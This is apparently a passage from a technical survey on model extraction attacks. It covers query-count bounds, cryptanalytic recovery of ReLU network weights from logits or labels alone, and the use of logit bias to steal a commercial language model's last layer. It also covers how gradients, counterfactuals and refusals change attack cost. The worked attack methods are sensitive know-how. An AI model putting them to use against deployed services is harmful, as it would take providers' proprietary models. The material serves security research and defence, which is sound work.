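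Das and colleagues proved the bound only for sign neurons and left the ReLU case as a conjecture. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) later extended it to other kinds of neuron, including ReLU. Shallow networks can also be hard to learn. *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Song, Vempala and colleagues, 2017) proved that some networks with a single hidden layer require exponentially many statistical queries, even when the inputs follow a log-concave distribution, which makes linear classifiers easy to copy.

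These results limit what one style of learning can do, but they don't limit how much information the replies contain. The deepest targets in the experiment had about 73,000 weights. If each weight takes 32 bits, then by the elimination formula 10 million random replies are enough for about 84% fidelity, provided the learner can search every possible setting of the weights. No computer can do that, but an attacker may find a shortcut. Jagielski and colleagues point out that their weight-recovery attack is not a statistical-query algorithm, because it examines how individual replies change between neighbouring inputs.

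### What changes for trained networks

Trained networks differ from the ones in these proofs, usually in ways that help the attacker. A random deep network maps similar inputs far apart, whereas training pushes a network to treat them alike. The MixMatch attacks relied on this when they reused labels for slightly shifted photographs. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that to avoid needing exponentially many queries, an attacker must either make assumptions about the target that a random network would violate or learn without statistical queries.

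The proofs also measure agreement on random inputs, while most attackers care about natural ones. Copies of the Fashion-MNIST classifier did far worse on random pixels than on ordinary pictures. The hardness results may therefore describe quite well how a trained network responds to inputs unlike its training data.

The upper bounds, by contrast, are far higher than the number of queries attackers need. A large network's VC dimension is at least on the order of its number of weights. Taking $d$ as the ImageNet target's 193 million weights and $\varepsilon$ as 5%, $d/\varepsilon$ comes to almost 4 billion queries. The experiments came close to 95% top-5 agreement with at most 1.3 million queries, mostly because of the photographs and their public labels. A provider that treated $d/\varepsilon$ as the minimum number of queries for an attack would overestimate its safety by a factor of thousands.

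Shafran and colleagues question reported attacks by comparing extraction with active learning. If the two are the same problem, they should need similar numbers of queries. Yet some extraction papers report using about 1,000 queries to copy a small neural network, or about 2,000 to copy a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and active-learning research reports less impressive results in such settings. Shafran and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the attacker's own data, which the formulas here include only where it narrows the class of candidates.

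### Bounds proved in 2025 and 2026

Recent proofs mostly concern simple models. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) studies attacks on models such as decision trees and compares each attack with an ideal attacker who already knows the model and only has to prove what it is. An attack $\mathcal{A}$ is $c$-competitive if, for every model $f$ in the class,

$$Q_{\mathcal{A}}^{f} \le c \cdot Q_{\text{opt}}^{f}$$

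where $Q_{\mathcal{A}}^{f}$ is the number of queries the attack makes and $Q_{\text{opt}}^{f}$ is the number the ideal attacker needs. For the fraud filter with a cutoff, the ideal attacker needs two queries, one on each side of the cutoff, so a ten-query binary search is 5-competitive. For the filter with one secret score, the ideal attacker needs one query and everyone else may need 1,023. The ratio shows how much of the cost comes from not knowing where to look.

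Replies that contain more than a label can change how fast the number of queries grows as the error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Gaikwad shows that when a server refuses to answer only near its decision boundary, the refusals reveal the boundary and reduce the number of queries needed to the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, even for distributions on which random refusals would keep it at $d/\varepsilon$. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) proves that a small number of targeted queries can recover a linear model's exact parameters when the replies include counterfactuals, altered inputs that would have received a different answer.

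Ajarra and Basu report that Liu and Moitra proved in 2025 that an attacker can learn any low-rank language model in polynomial time, using queries that condition on text the attacker supplies. A low-rank model is, roughly, one that predicts how a text will continue from a limited summary of what came before. This is another upper bound, so it shows that extraction is feasible but doesn't set a minimum number of queries. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* reports that, for many classes of model, researchers don't yet know how many queries complete extraction requires.

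## How many queries does it take to recover the weights themselves?

In experiments on small ReLU networks with one hidden layer (a single layer of neurons between input and output), recovering all the weights took about 12 queries per weight when the replies contained precise logits. Weight recovery involves no training, so it avoids the randomness that kept trained copies of a clothing classifier near 93% fidelity. But it requires far more from the interface, and it gets much harder as networks get deeper.

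### Reading weights from bends

A network with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU neurons, each of which is off and outputs zero while its weighted sum is negative, has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i) + c$$

Along any line through the input space, the graph of the output is straight as long as no neuron switches on or off. The output is thus made of straight pieces, or piecewise linear, and it bends only at critical points, the inputs where some neuron's sum is exactly zero.

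The attack by Jagielski and colleagues finds these bends and works backwards to the weights. Suppose the target has two inputs and two neurons:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3\max(0,\; 2x_1 - 4x_2 + 1) + \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 3)$$

The attacker knows the layout but none of the numbers, and starts by looking along a line for bends, where the slope changes. Along $x_2 = 0$, the output is 0 until $x_1 = -0.5$, then rises with a slope of 6 until $x_1 = 3$, and then with a slope of 7. To find a bend, the attacker measures the output and slope at two points, extends both straight lines and calculates where they meet. The lines from $x_1 = -2$ (output 0, slope 0) and $x_1 = 2$ (output 15, slope 6) meet at $-0.5$, where the output should be 0. One more query confirms this, so there is only one bend between the two points. If the attacker had started from $-2$ and 4, the lines would have met at $x_1 = 0$ with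 a predicted output of 0. The target returns 3 there, so the interval contains more than one bend, and the attacker splits it and tries again. This method takes a fixed number of queries per bend, while ordinary binary search needs more queries for every extra bit of precision.

Only one neuron switches at the critical point $(-0.5, 0)$. The other neuron contributes the same slope on both sides, so its contribution cancels when the attacker subtracts one slope from the other. The slope changes by 6 ($3 \times 2$) in the $x_1$ direction and by 12 ($3 \times 4$) in the $x_2$ direction. The attacker can't separate the 3 from the other factors, but the ratio shows that the second weight is twice the size of the first. Moving both inputs together changes the slope by 6, the difference between 12 and 6. The change would be 18 if the weights had the same sign, so they have opposite signs and are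 in the ratio 1 to $-2$. The neuron's weighted sum plus bias must be zero at the critical point, so the bias is 0.5. The same measurements at $(3, 0)$ give the other neuron's weights as 1 and 1 and its bias as $-3$.

This leaves only the overall sign of each neuron's weights and bias unknown. Weights of 1 and $-2$ with a bias of 0.5 produce the same critical points as weights of $-1$ and 2 with a bias of $-0.5$, but the neuron would be on for the opposite side. To find the sign, the attacker steps away from the critical point in a direction that changes this neuron's sum but not the other's. The target returns 6 at $(-\tfrac{1}{6}, -\tfrac{1}{3})$, where $x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5 = 1$. At the mirror-image point $(-\tfrac{5}{6}, \tfrac{1}{3})$ it returns 0, the same as at the critical point. The neuron is therefore on where $x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5$ is positive.

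The attacker can now calculate both neurons' outputs for any input, so the remaining unknowns appear only in linear equations. The replies at $(-0.5, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$ are 0, 3 and 28:

$$c = 0, \qquad 0.5\,a_1 + c = 3, \qquad 4.5\,a_1 + a_2 + c = 28$$

The solution is $a_1 = 6$, $a_2 = 1$ and $c = 0$, and the copy $6\max(0,\, x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5) + \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ equals the target everywhere. Real replies contain rounding errors, so the attacker collects more equations than unknowns and takes the least-squares solution, which minimizes the total squared error.

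### Twelve queries per weight

Jagielski and colleagues ran this attack on handwritten-digit classifiers with 784 inputs, assuming the interface returned 64-bit logits. They also tried a hybrid version that repairs errors by training. Fidelity is the share of the 10,000 MNIST test digits to which the copy and the original give the same label.

| Weights | Queries | Queries per weight | Fidelity, recovery only | Fidelity, hybrid |
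|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | $2^{17.2}$ (150,000) | 12 | 100% | – |
| 25,000 | $2^{18.2}$ (300,000) | 12 | 100% | – |
| 50,000 | $2^{19.2}$ (600,000) | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | $2^{20.2}$ (1.2 million) | 12 | 99.98% | 100% |
| 200,000 | $2^{21.2}$ (2.4 million) | 12 | – | 99.95% |
| 400,000 | $2^{22.2}$ (4.8 million) | 12 | – | 99.31% |

The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of weights because the attacker measures the weights one at a time. A network with $d$ inputs and $h$ neurons has $dh$ weights in its first layer. Each weight takes about eight queries, four for its size (two for the slope on each side of the bend) and four for its sign relative to the neuron's first weight. Repeated measurements may explain why the actual figure is 12. The other steps add little. Finding the bends takes on the order of $h \log h$ queries, determining each neuron's overall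 sign takes three, and the last layer can reuse earlier replies. Jagielski and colleagues argue that an attacker without other information can't avoid linear growth, since there are $dh$ unknown numbers to determine.

Weight recovery doesn't depend on the attacker's data or on the quality of the target. The researchers also attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same simple design, which were only 29% to 46% accurate. Copies of those with fewer than 200,000 weights gave the same predictions as the originals on every test image. But weight recovery takes many queries, using about as many to recover 12,500 weights as the learning-based attack used on the 193-million-weight ImageNet classifier.

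### Repairing errors by training

Fidelity falls in larger networks because about one slope measurement in 10,000 goes wrong. A copy of a network with 12,500 weights should have about one wrong weight, and a copy of a network with 100,000 should have about ten. One wrong weight would do little harm by itself, but the attacker uses the weights to calculate the neuron's bias, and a wrong bias distorts the neuron's sum on every input. The errors then carry over into the last layer.

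In the hybrid attack, Jagielski and colleagues keep the recovered first-layer weights $\hat A$ and biases $\hat b$ fixed and train only a correction to the biases, $W_0$, and the last layer, $W_1$ and $W_2$:

$$\min_{W_0, W_1, W_2}\; \mathbb{E}_x \big\| f(x) - \big(W_1 \max(0,\; \hat A x + \hat b + W_0) + W_2\big) \big\|$$

Most of the weights are already in place, so this training can drift much less from the target than training from random weights can. The attack still takes about 12 queries per weight, but the attacker now needs some suitable inputs to train on.

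The size of the improvement is unclear. Jagielski and colleagues describe a 128-neuron copy whose fidelity rose from 80% to 99.75%. But a digit network with 128 neurons has about 100,000 weights, and the table lists an average fidelity of 99.98% for that size over five attacks, before any repair. A single 80% result would have lowered that average to 96% or less, so the example must come from another run.

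### Deeper networks

In a network with several hidden layers, a bend could belong to any layer, and the attacker can directly set only the first layer's inputs. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treat the weights as a secret key and recover them one layer at a time, as a codebreaker might strip the rounds from a cipher. Once they know the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and attack the remaining layers as a shallower network.

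To sort the critical points by layer, the attack runs the first-layer calculation at each one. Points from the same first-layer neuron give matching weight ratios, while points from deeper layers do not.

On average, half the neurons in the previous layer are off for any given input, and a critical point gives no information about the weights attached to them. The attacker therefore combines partial results from several critical points for each neuron. If one point gives weights of (1, 3, unknown) and another gives (unknown, 6, 4), halving the second list makes the shared weight match, and the full list is (1, 3, 2).

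Errors also grow with depth. An error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer becomes $10^{-4}$ in the second, which can make recovery of the third layer fail completely. Carlini and colleagues use the rough copy to predict where a neuron's critical points should be, search the target near those predictions for the true positions, and solve for the weights again. This reduces the relative error in a layer's weights from about $2^{-15}$ to $2^{-35}$.

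They judge success by how closely the outputs match, a stricter test than label agreement. Two models are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs $S$ if

$$\Pr_{x \in S}\big[\,|f(x) - \hat f(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

When $\delta = 0$, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every input in the set. In the table, 80-40-20-1 means 80 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons, and one output.

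| Network | Weights | Queries | Queries per weight | Largest possible output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | $2^{19.2}$ (600,000) | 24 | $2^{-27.4}$ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | $2^{21.5}$ (3 million) | 30 | $2^{-24.7}$ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | $2^{16.0}$ (66,000) | 312 | $2^{-38.0}$ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | $2^{17.1}$ (140,000) | 334 | $2^{-38.7}$ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | $2^{17.8}$ (228,000) | 206 | $2^{-23.4}$ |
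| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | $2^{18.5}$ (371,000) | 92 | $2^{-40.4}$ |

The new attack extracted the 784-128-1 network in less than an hour. It used about two and a half times as many queries as the earlier attack, but its copy's largest error on a billion random inputs was about $10^{-8}$, compared with 28 for the earlier copy. A few bad weights can cause large errors on unusual inputs, and a test on ordinary digits can easily miss them. The figure of 12 queries per weight therefore applies when the network has one hidden layer and the attacker mainly wants matching labels.

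The deep networks in the table are tiny partly because Carlini and colleagues generally had to try every combination of neuron signs in a layer, or $2^n$ combinations for $n$ neurons. That is about a million for a layer of 20 neurons and more than $10^{77}$ for a layer of 256, so attacking wide layers needed few queries but an impossible amount of computing.

### Signs, ratios and unfair comparisons

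*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed the exhaustive search. At a neuron's critical point, the attacker nudges the input in two opposite directions, chosen to change that neuron's sum a lot and the others little. In one direction the neuron is on and passes the change to the output, while in the other it is off and blocks it, so the direction with the larger change in output is usually the neuron's active side. Other neurons sometimes mask the effect, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 critical points and takes the majority result.

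They tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights, and found all 2,048 signs in about half an hour on a 256-core computer. The test covered only the signs, and they did not time the recovery of the weight ratios. *Model Extraction from Neural Networks*, a Schneier on Security blog post about the result, calls it "much more theoretical than practical".

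Foerster and colleagues combined the ratio and sign methods in one program and timed the whole attack. They found that 15 critical points per neuron work about as well as 200. The neurons that remain difficult have close neighbours with similar weights, so a nudge aimed at one also moves the others, which is why more tests don't help. Their version recovered a digit classifier with two hidden layers and 16,721 weights in 98 minutes, compared with at least 150 minutes before. For larger models, finding the signs took as little as 0.002% of the total time, so recovering the ratios is now the slow part.

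Foerster and colleagues also argue that some reported improvements come from unfair comparisons. Researchers have compared attacks on networks trained on random data with attacks on networks trained on standard image collections, where attacks recover noticeably more neurons correctly. They have also compared results across networks that differed in size, depth or the random values their training started from, and across attacks that used different random choices. The published figures are therefore better evidence of what attacks can achieve than of which method is best.

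*Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that earlier work had recovered weight ratios only in networks of up to three layers, and it attributes the failures on deeper networks to two problems. First, the equations for a deep neuron may not contain enough independent information, because the layers before it let through only part of the variation in the input. If 20 neurons feed into the target neuron but their outputs vary in only 12 independent ways, the attacker can't solve for 20 weights. Second, deeper networks have many more critical points from later layers, and the attack wrongly assigns some of them to the layer it is working on. The attacker can address this second problem by identifying the later-layer points and discarding them.

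Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture. Two papers from September 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, attempt extraction without this assumption.

### Weights from labels alone

The early attacks all needed raw outputs or precise scores, and the researchers behind them regarded a label-only interface as a defence. In 2024, *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, by Chen, Dong and colleagues, showed that this defence is incomplete. The target model has two classes and returns only a label, which tells the attacker whether the model's output is above zero.

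The attacker finds two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them to reach a point very close to the boundary between the labels. The network is linear near that point, so the boundary there is flat. The attacker then searches for the boundary along each input direction to learn its tilt, which reveals a combination of the network's weights. Each pattern of on and off neurons gives a different tilt, and $n + 1$ well-chosen patterns are enough to work out all the weights of a network with $n$ neurons.

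This attack can locate the boundary more precisely with few extra queries, because each query halves the remaining distance. For a network with 8,201 weights, locating the boundary a hundred times more precisely took 14% more queries and cut the largest weight error from $2^{-10.4}$ to $2^{-17.8}$.

The number of queries doubles with each extra neuron. Computing time grows roughly as $n \cdot 2^{n^2 + n + k}$ for $n$ neurons in $k$ hidden layers, because the attacker doesn't know which neurons were on at each point. With one hidden layer, going from four neurons to eight multiplies the work by about $10^{16}$. Chen and colleagues therefore limited their experiments to at most four hidden neurons. They reached 100,489 weights by giving such a network 25,120 inputs. Recovering it took about 107 million queries, or about 1,060 per weight, and the largest weight error was $2^{-23.2}$. Classifiers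 with 1,573 weights, which they trained to tell two digits apart, took about 1.3 million queries. Each attack took at most several hours on a single processor core.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) introduced an attack that avoids this exponential growth. The attack uses bends in the boundary. The boundary bends wherever it crosses a point at which a neuron switches, so each bend gives information about that neuron's weights. One bend only narrows the possible weight ratios, so the attacker combines several from the same neuron.

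But the attack depends on observing the neuron switch. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that a single neuron that is almost always on can block the attack, and that ignoring the neuron causes a significant error. Observing such a neuron switch becomes exponentially harder with depth, so they conclude that label-only extraction doesn't always take polynomial time. Canales-Martínez and colleagues were less concerned about such neurons, because an attacker with precise outputs can treat an always-on neuron as part of the next layer's linear calculation. Ito and colleagues propose cross-layer extraction to get around the problem.

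*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) carries out the whole label-only attack on trained networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons. It recovers every neuron except those that never or almost never switch on, and the copies agree with their targets on over 98% of inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Agreement on real inputs could be higher or lower. The attack still needs many queries, mostly because the attacker has to collect so many bends.

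Other recent work assumes the attacker has some help. *Normal Alignment* (2026) finds signs from labels but assumes that an earlier stage has already recovered the ratios. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), some tests on a network with 3,072 inputs were only partly black-box.

In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who could see the target's internal values and even its parameters. On the largest network, this attacker recovered none of the neurons in the deepest ReLU layer. Replacing ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which lets a small fraction of a negative sum through, raised that to between 51 and 57. When they trained copies on the target's labels, a copy with many wrong signs could still agree closely with the target, so high fidelity doesn't show that an attacker has found the weights.

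### A language model's last layer

Attackers have recovered exact weights from a commercial language model, but only from its last layer. At each step a language model turns the text so far into a list of $h$ internal numbers, $s$. It then multiplies them by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get the logits:

$$z = W s$$

The vocabulary may contain tens of thousands of tokens, while $h$ is only a few thousand, so the logits can vary in only $h$ independent ways. Suppose $h$ were 1 and the vocabulary had three tokens with weights 2, 4 and $-6$. Every reply would be a multiple of $(1, 2, -3)$, and an attacker could work out $h$ and the proportions of the weights from a few replies. For larger $h$, the attacker collects the logits for slightly more than $h$ prompts and counts the independent directions they span to find $h$. A standard factorisation then gives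 $W$ up to multiplication by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix, which the attacker can't determine from replies of this kind.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues carried out this attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For under $20 they recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models and confirmed that $h$ was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found $h$ for gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000.

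OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the logits of tokens they chose. The attackers raised four new tokens and a reference token into the top five, read off the probabilities and subtracted the increase. Each query therefore revealed four logits. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the attack takes about $V/4$ queries per prompt and about $h$ prompts, or a quarter of a query per weight. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and $h = 1{,}024$, that is about 13 million queries for 51 million weights.

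The researchers suggested, among other defences, that providers refuse requests that both change the logits and ask for probabilities. In response, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. A successful attack still reveals nothing about the weights of the earlier layers, because only the last layer acts directly on the logits, and it has no neurons that switch on and off.

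### What still protects large models

Depth remains the main obstacle to recovering a whole model, for the reasons that stopped attacks on much smaller networks. These methods also don't handle some parts of large models. They rely on critical points, which exist only where a neuron's output bends sharply, and many language models use smooth neurons. Cryptographers have started to work on this, and a CRYPTO 2026 paper extends the attacks to non-linear activations.

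Most of these attacks also need inputs that the attacker can change by tiny amounts. An attacker can change a pixel's value from 0.500 to 0.501 if the interface accepts such numbers, but a language model's text interface accepts only whole tokens, so the attacker can't make such small changes.

Rounding the replies causes a similar problem. If two inputs are 0.001 apart and the slope between them is 1, their outputs differ by 0.001, and an interface that rounds to two decimals will usually return the same number for both. Moving the inputs further apart makes the difference visible, but other neurons may then switch on or off between them and spoil the measurement. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) identifies limited precision as a problem even without deliberate rounding, because current methods need very accurate weight ratios. Rounding is only a partial defence, since rounded scores usually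 still reveal the label, and label-only attacks work on small networks. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) finds that attacks using only the top few scores also take polynomial time for networks of PReLU neurons, a relative of ReLU.

Even if researchers overcame all these problems, the number of weights would keep the query count high. At 12 queries per weight, the 193-million-weight ImageNet classifier would take 2.3 billion queries, or about $1.2 million at Google's 2016 price. A language model with 100 billion weights would take 1.2 trillion queries, or 38 years at 1,000 queries a second. An attacker who could read many logits from each reply might need far fewer, as the attack on the last layer did.

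## How much does the content of each reply change the value of a query?

At the rates of the weight-recovery attacks, 100,000 queries would recover about 94 weights from labels, 8,300 from precise logits and 400,000 from an interface that reveals four of a language model's logits per reply. The largest figure is over 4,000 times the smallest, although the comparison is rough because the attacks targeted different kinds of network. How much a query budget limits extraction therefore depends heavily on what each reply contains.

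### Labels and scores

The fraud filter with a secret cutoff shows why probability scores are more useful than labels. Suppose the cutoff is a risk score of 500, and the filter blocks a transaction when its probability of fraud, $p$, reaches one half. If $p$ follows a logistic curve, then $\ln(p/(1-p))$ is a straight-line function of the risk score, so two points determine it. Transactions with risk scores of 100 and 200 might return probabilities of 0.018 and 0.047, which convert to about $-4$ and $-3$. The line rises by 1 for every 100 points, so it reaches zero, where $p$ is one half, at 500.

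An attacker who sees only labels would do better to send 512 and then 256. That leaves 256 possible cutoffs, and the attacker can guess the middle one. The table compares the copies after two queries, assuming all risk scores are equally common.

| Reply | Estimated cutoff | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 384 | 88.7% |
| Probability, two decimals | 511 | 98.9% |
| Probability, three decimals | 504 | 99.6% |
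| Probability, unrounded | 500 | 100% |

Scores help less when the attacker trains a copy instead of solving equations. In the ImageNet attack by Jagielski and colleagues, returning only the five highest of the 1,000 scores lowered the copies' top-5 fidelity by less than one percentage point. A confident classifier gives most classes scores close to zero, and these probably added little to the training. Hiding the other 995 scores would therefore have been a weak defence.

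### Gradients and feature attributions

Some services also explain their predictions. A gradient explanation lists how quickly the model's score would change if each input feature changed slightly. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. The best-known attribution methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's predictions near the input, and SHAP, which divides the prediction among the features using a formula from game theory. A counterfactual explanation gives a similar input that would have received a different answer, such as the same loan application with a higher income.

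An attacker who receives gradients instead of labels can need far fewer queries. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment by Milli and others in which a copy of a digit classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. For a ReLU network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $h$ neurons, Milli and others also found that about $h \log h$ gradient queries are enough under certain conditions, while label queries must number at least on the order of $dh$. With 784 inputs and 128 neurons, that is roughly 900 queries compared with 100,000, ignoring constants. However, each gradient contains 784 numbers, so the attacker makes fewer requests but doesn't receive less data.

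Gradients also help attackers who have no natural images. A gradient explanation supplies the gradients that DFME has to estimate with extra queries. The MEGEX attack used this to reach 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, where DFME needed 20 million. Smoothed or averaged gradients worked less well on CIFAR-10, so the benefit depends on how closely the explanation matches the true gradient.

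Feature attributions seem to be worth much less. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier attack, Autolycus, which creates new queries by changing a few features of an input at a time. Autolycus uses LIME or SHAP to choose the features. LIME also sorts the values of each continuous feature into bins and returns the edges of the bin that contains the input. Autolycus uses these edges to decide how much to change the feature. *CUTPURSE* tested the attributions and the bin edges separately on 30 targets (five kinds of simple model on each of six tabular datasets). The attacker could make up to 1,000 queries (100 for the smallest dataset), and each reply included the probability of every class.

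Choosing features by their SHAP ranking instead of at random lowered fidelity by 0.16 points on average, and choosing them by LIME lowered it by 0.64 points, but neither change differs reliably from zero. LIME's bin edges raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by 41 points on the target where they helped most. By default, LIME puts these edges at the quartiles of a background dataset, so they depend on the data and not on the target. Attackers can calculate quartiles from their own data, and on the 12 targets where the edges had clearly helped, the attacker's own edges worked as well as the service's.

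| Attack | Fidelity, logistic regression on crop data | Average over 30 targets |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations or bin edges | 38.9% | 68.8% |
| Service's feature ranking | 39.5% | 69.6% |
| Service's ranking and bin edges | 80.4% | 76.3% |
| Attacker's own bin edges, no explanations | 82.3% | 76.8% |
| CUTPURSE, no explanations | 91.6% | 80.1% |

CUTPURSE adds more varied queries and a search for the boundary between inputs with different labels. Comparing only the first and third rows would make the explanations seem responsible for an improvement that the attacker could have had without them. But the attacker needs suitable data. When it had examples of only 6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of the 10 classes in a dataset of handwritten digits, the service's edges were better by 5.4 points on average. CUTPURSE also did worse than Autolycus on datasets with only categorical features. Magara and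 colleagues limit their conclusions to the default settings of LIME and SHAP on tabular classifiers.

### Why counterfactuals locate the boundary

An attacker can't calculate a counterfactual from its own data, because the answer depends on the target's decision boundary. If the counterfactual is the closest input with a different label, the attacker learns from one reply that the boundary passes through or immediately beside that input, and that every input closer to the query has the query's label.

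A single counterfactual, the point on the decision boundary closest to the query, can be enough to recover a whole linear classifier. Suppose the boundary is $2x_1 - x_2 = 3$ and the attacker sends $(4, 0)$. With straight-line distance, the counterfactual is $(2, 1)$. The shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the boundary is the line through $(2, 1)$ perpendicular to the step from the query to the counterfactual, $(-2, 1)$. That line is $2x_1 - x_2 = 3$, the target's own boundary.

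Other ways of measuring distance reveal less. If the service instead minimises the total change across features, it changes only $x_1$, because that feature has the larger weight, and returns $(1.5, 0)$. A classifier that ignored $x_2$ and had its boundary at $x_1 = 1.5$ would give the same reply, so the attacker needs another query. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* gives the number of queries that is enough in each case for a model with $p$ features, and also covers robust counterfactuals, which keep their new label after small changes. The table adds the figures for scores and gradients.

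| Reply | Queries that recover a linear model | With 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Precise score | $p + 1$ | 101 |
| Score and its gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual, total or largest change | $p + 1$ | 101 |
| Robust counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1, plus 1 label | 2 |
| Robust counterfactual, total or largest change | $p + 1$, plus $p + 1$ labels | 202 |

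The counts for counterfactuals assume that the service finds the exact closest point, that the attacker can send any numbers and that the attacker knows which distance the service uses. They also assume that the first query isn't on the boundary. By choosing another distance, a provider can make extraction take about 100 times as many queries in this example, but 101 queries is still very few.

Gaikwad measured the value of counterfactuals for a copy trained in the usual way. The targets were logistic regressions on seven two-class tasks involving tables, images and text. For one task, predicting income from census data with 68 features, Gaikwad compared three attackers with equal query budgets. The first sent random inputs and received only labels. The second chose its inputs with ActiveThief and also received only labels. The third sent random inputs and received a label and the closest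 counterfactual for each.

| Queries | Fidelity, random inputs and labels | ActiveThief, labels | Random inputs, labels and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.8% | 63.1% | 87.6% |
| 50 | 80.8% | 81.5% | 90.5% |
| 200 | 90.5% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| 1,000 | 97.6% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

These counterfactuals were exact under straight-line distance, so a single reply should have been enough to calculate the target. The trained copy was still wrong on 12.4% of inputs after five replies, because the attacker added the counterfactuals to an ordinary training set instead of using their geometry. The experiment therefore underestimates how much counterfactuals reveal about linear models.

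The preprint's main claim is that attacks using counterfactuals need up to 200 times fewer queries than ActiveThief, a published label-only attack. The factor of 200 comes from two text tasks, sentiment and toxic comments, at 98% fidelity. Gaikwad ran ActiveThief only on the income task, so the factor apparently compares counterfactuals with random label queries. On the other five tasks, the reduction ranged from about 5 to 40 times.

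### Copying trees exactly

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* describes an attack that exactly recovers a decision tree, or a single tree equivalent to a random forest. The attacker sends the centre of the input space and asks for the closest counterfactual. If $(0.5, 0.5)$ returns $(0.5, 0.4)$, only the second feature changed, so the tree must split that feature at 0.4. The attacker cuts the space there and repeats the process at the centre of each part, now asking for the closest counterfactual within that part. When none exists, the whole part has one label. The copy is exact once no parts remain to be searched.

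The number of queries depends on how the tree's splits are distributed. If feature $i$ has $s_i$ different split values, the splits divide the space into at most $\prod_i (s_i + 1)$ boxes. In the worst case the attack needs one query for every box and one for every cut, a total of

$$2\prod_i (s_i + 1) - 1$$

Twenty splits give 121 boxes and at most 241 queries when divided evenly between two features, but 59,049 boxes and at most 118,097 queries when spread over ten features, two on each. In both cases, an ideal attacker who already knows the tree needs at least 41 queries. The analysis proves that no attack that divides up the space in this way can guarantee a better ratio to this minimum.

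In experiments, this attack had higher fidelity than earlier ones at every budget. It also needed orders of magnitude fewer queries to reach an exact copy than an older method that needed the service to reveal which branch of the tree an input had reached. But it requires a service that finds the closest counterfactual inside any region the attacker chooses, and Magara and colleagues point out that real services rarely offer this. Two attacks that train a surrogate on counterfactuals did better with approximate ones than with the closest ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied.

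### Refusing to answer

A service can also decline to answer, for example by sending a transaction for human review. Gaikwad compares two rules for a two-class classifier that declines a fixed share of ordinary inputs. One rule declines inputs at random, and the other declines those closest to the decision boundary.

Declining queries near the boundary protects against an attacker who already knows the model and wants to get an input accepted with as little change as possible. In a simulation with two of the seven targets, the attacker had 50 attempts per trial. The attacker succeeded in all 200 trials when the service declined 30% of queries at random, but never when it declined every query near the boundary.

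However, refusals near the boundary show someone copying the model roughly where the boundary is. Gaikwad therefore claims a rate of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries under that rule, compared with $d/\varepsilon$ in the worst case under random abstention. For $d = 100$ and 99% fidelity, these rates give about 660 and 10,000 queries.

The proof of the larger figure has a gap. It uses $d$ hard inputs whose labels the attacker must learn separately, each so rare that a random query finds it with probability about $\varepsilon/d$. It then assumes that an attacker who chooses queries can't find these inputs more often than that. But in the same preprint's model, the attacker can send any input, including very rare ones. An attacker who knows where the hard inputs are can send each of them and repeat any query the service declines. With 100 hard inputs and 30% abstention, that takes about 143 queries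 on average.

The smaller figure requires every candidate model to change its answer at most once along certain lines through the input space, so that the attacker can find the change by repeated halving. Labels are enough for this, even if the service declines some queries at random, because the attacker can repeat the unanswered ones. With 30% abstention, the total rises from about 660 to 940 queries, still far below 10,000. The condition creates a further problem for the comparison, because the filter that blocks a single secret score can require about $1/\varepsilon$ label queries, but its answer changes twice, so it doesn't meet the condition.

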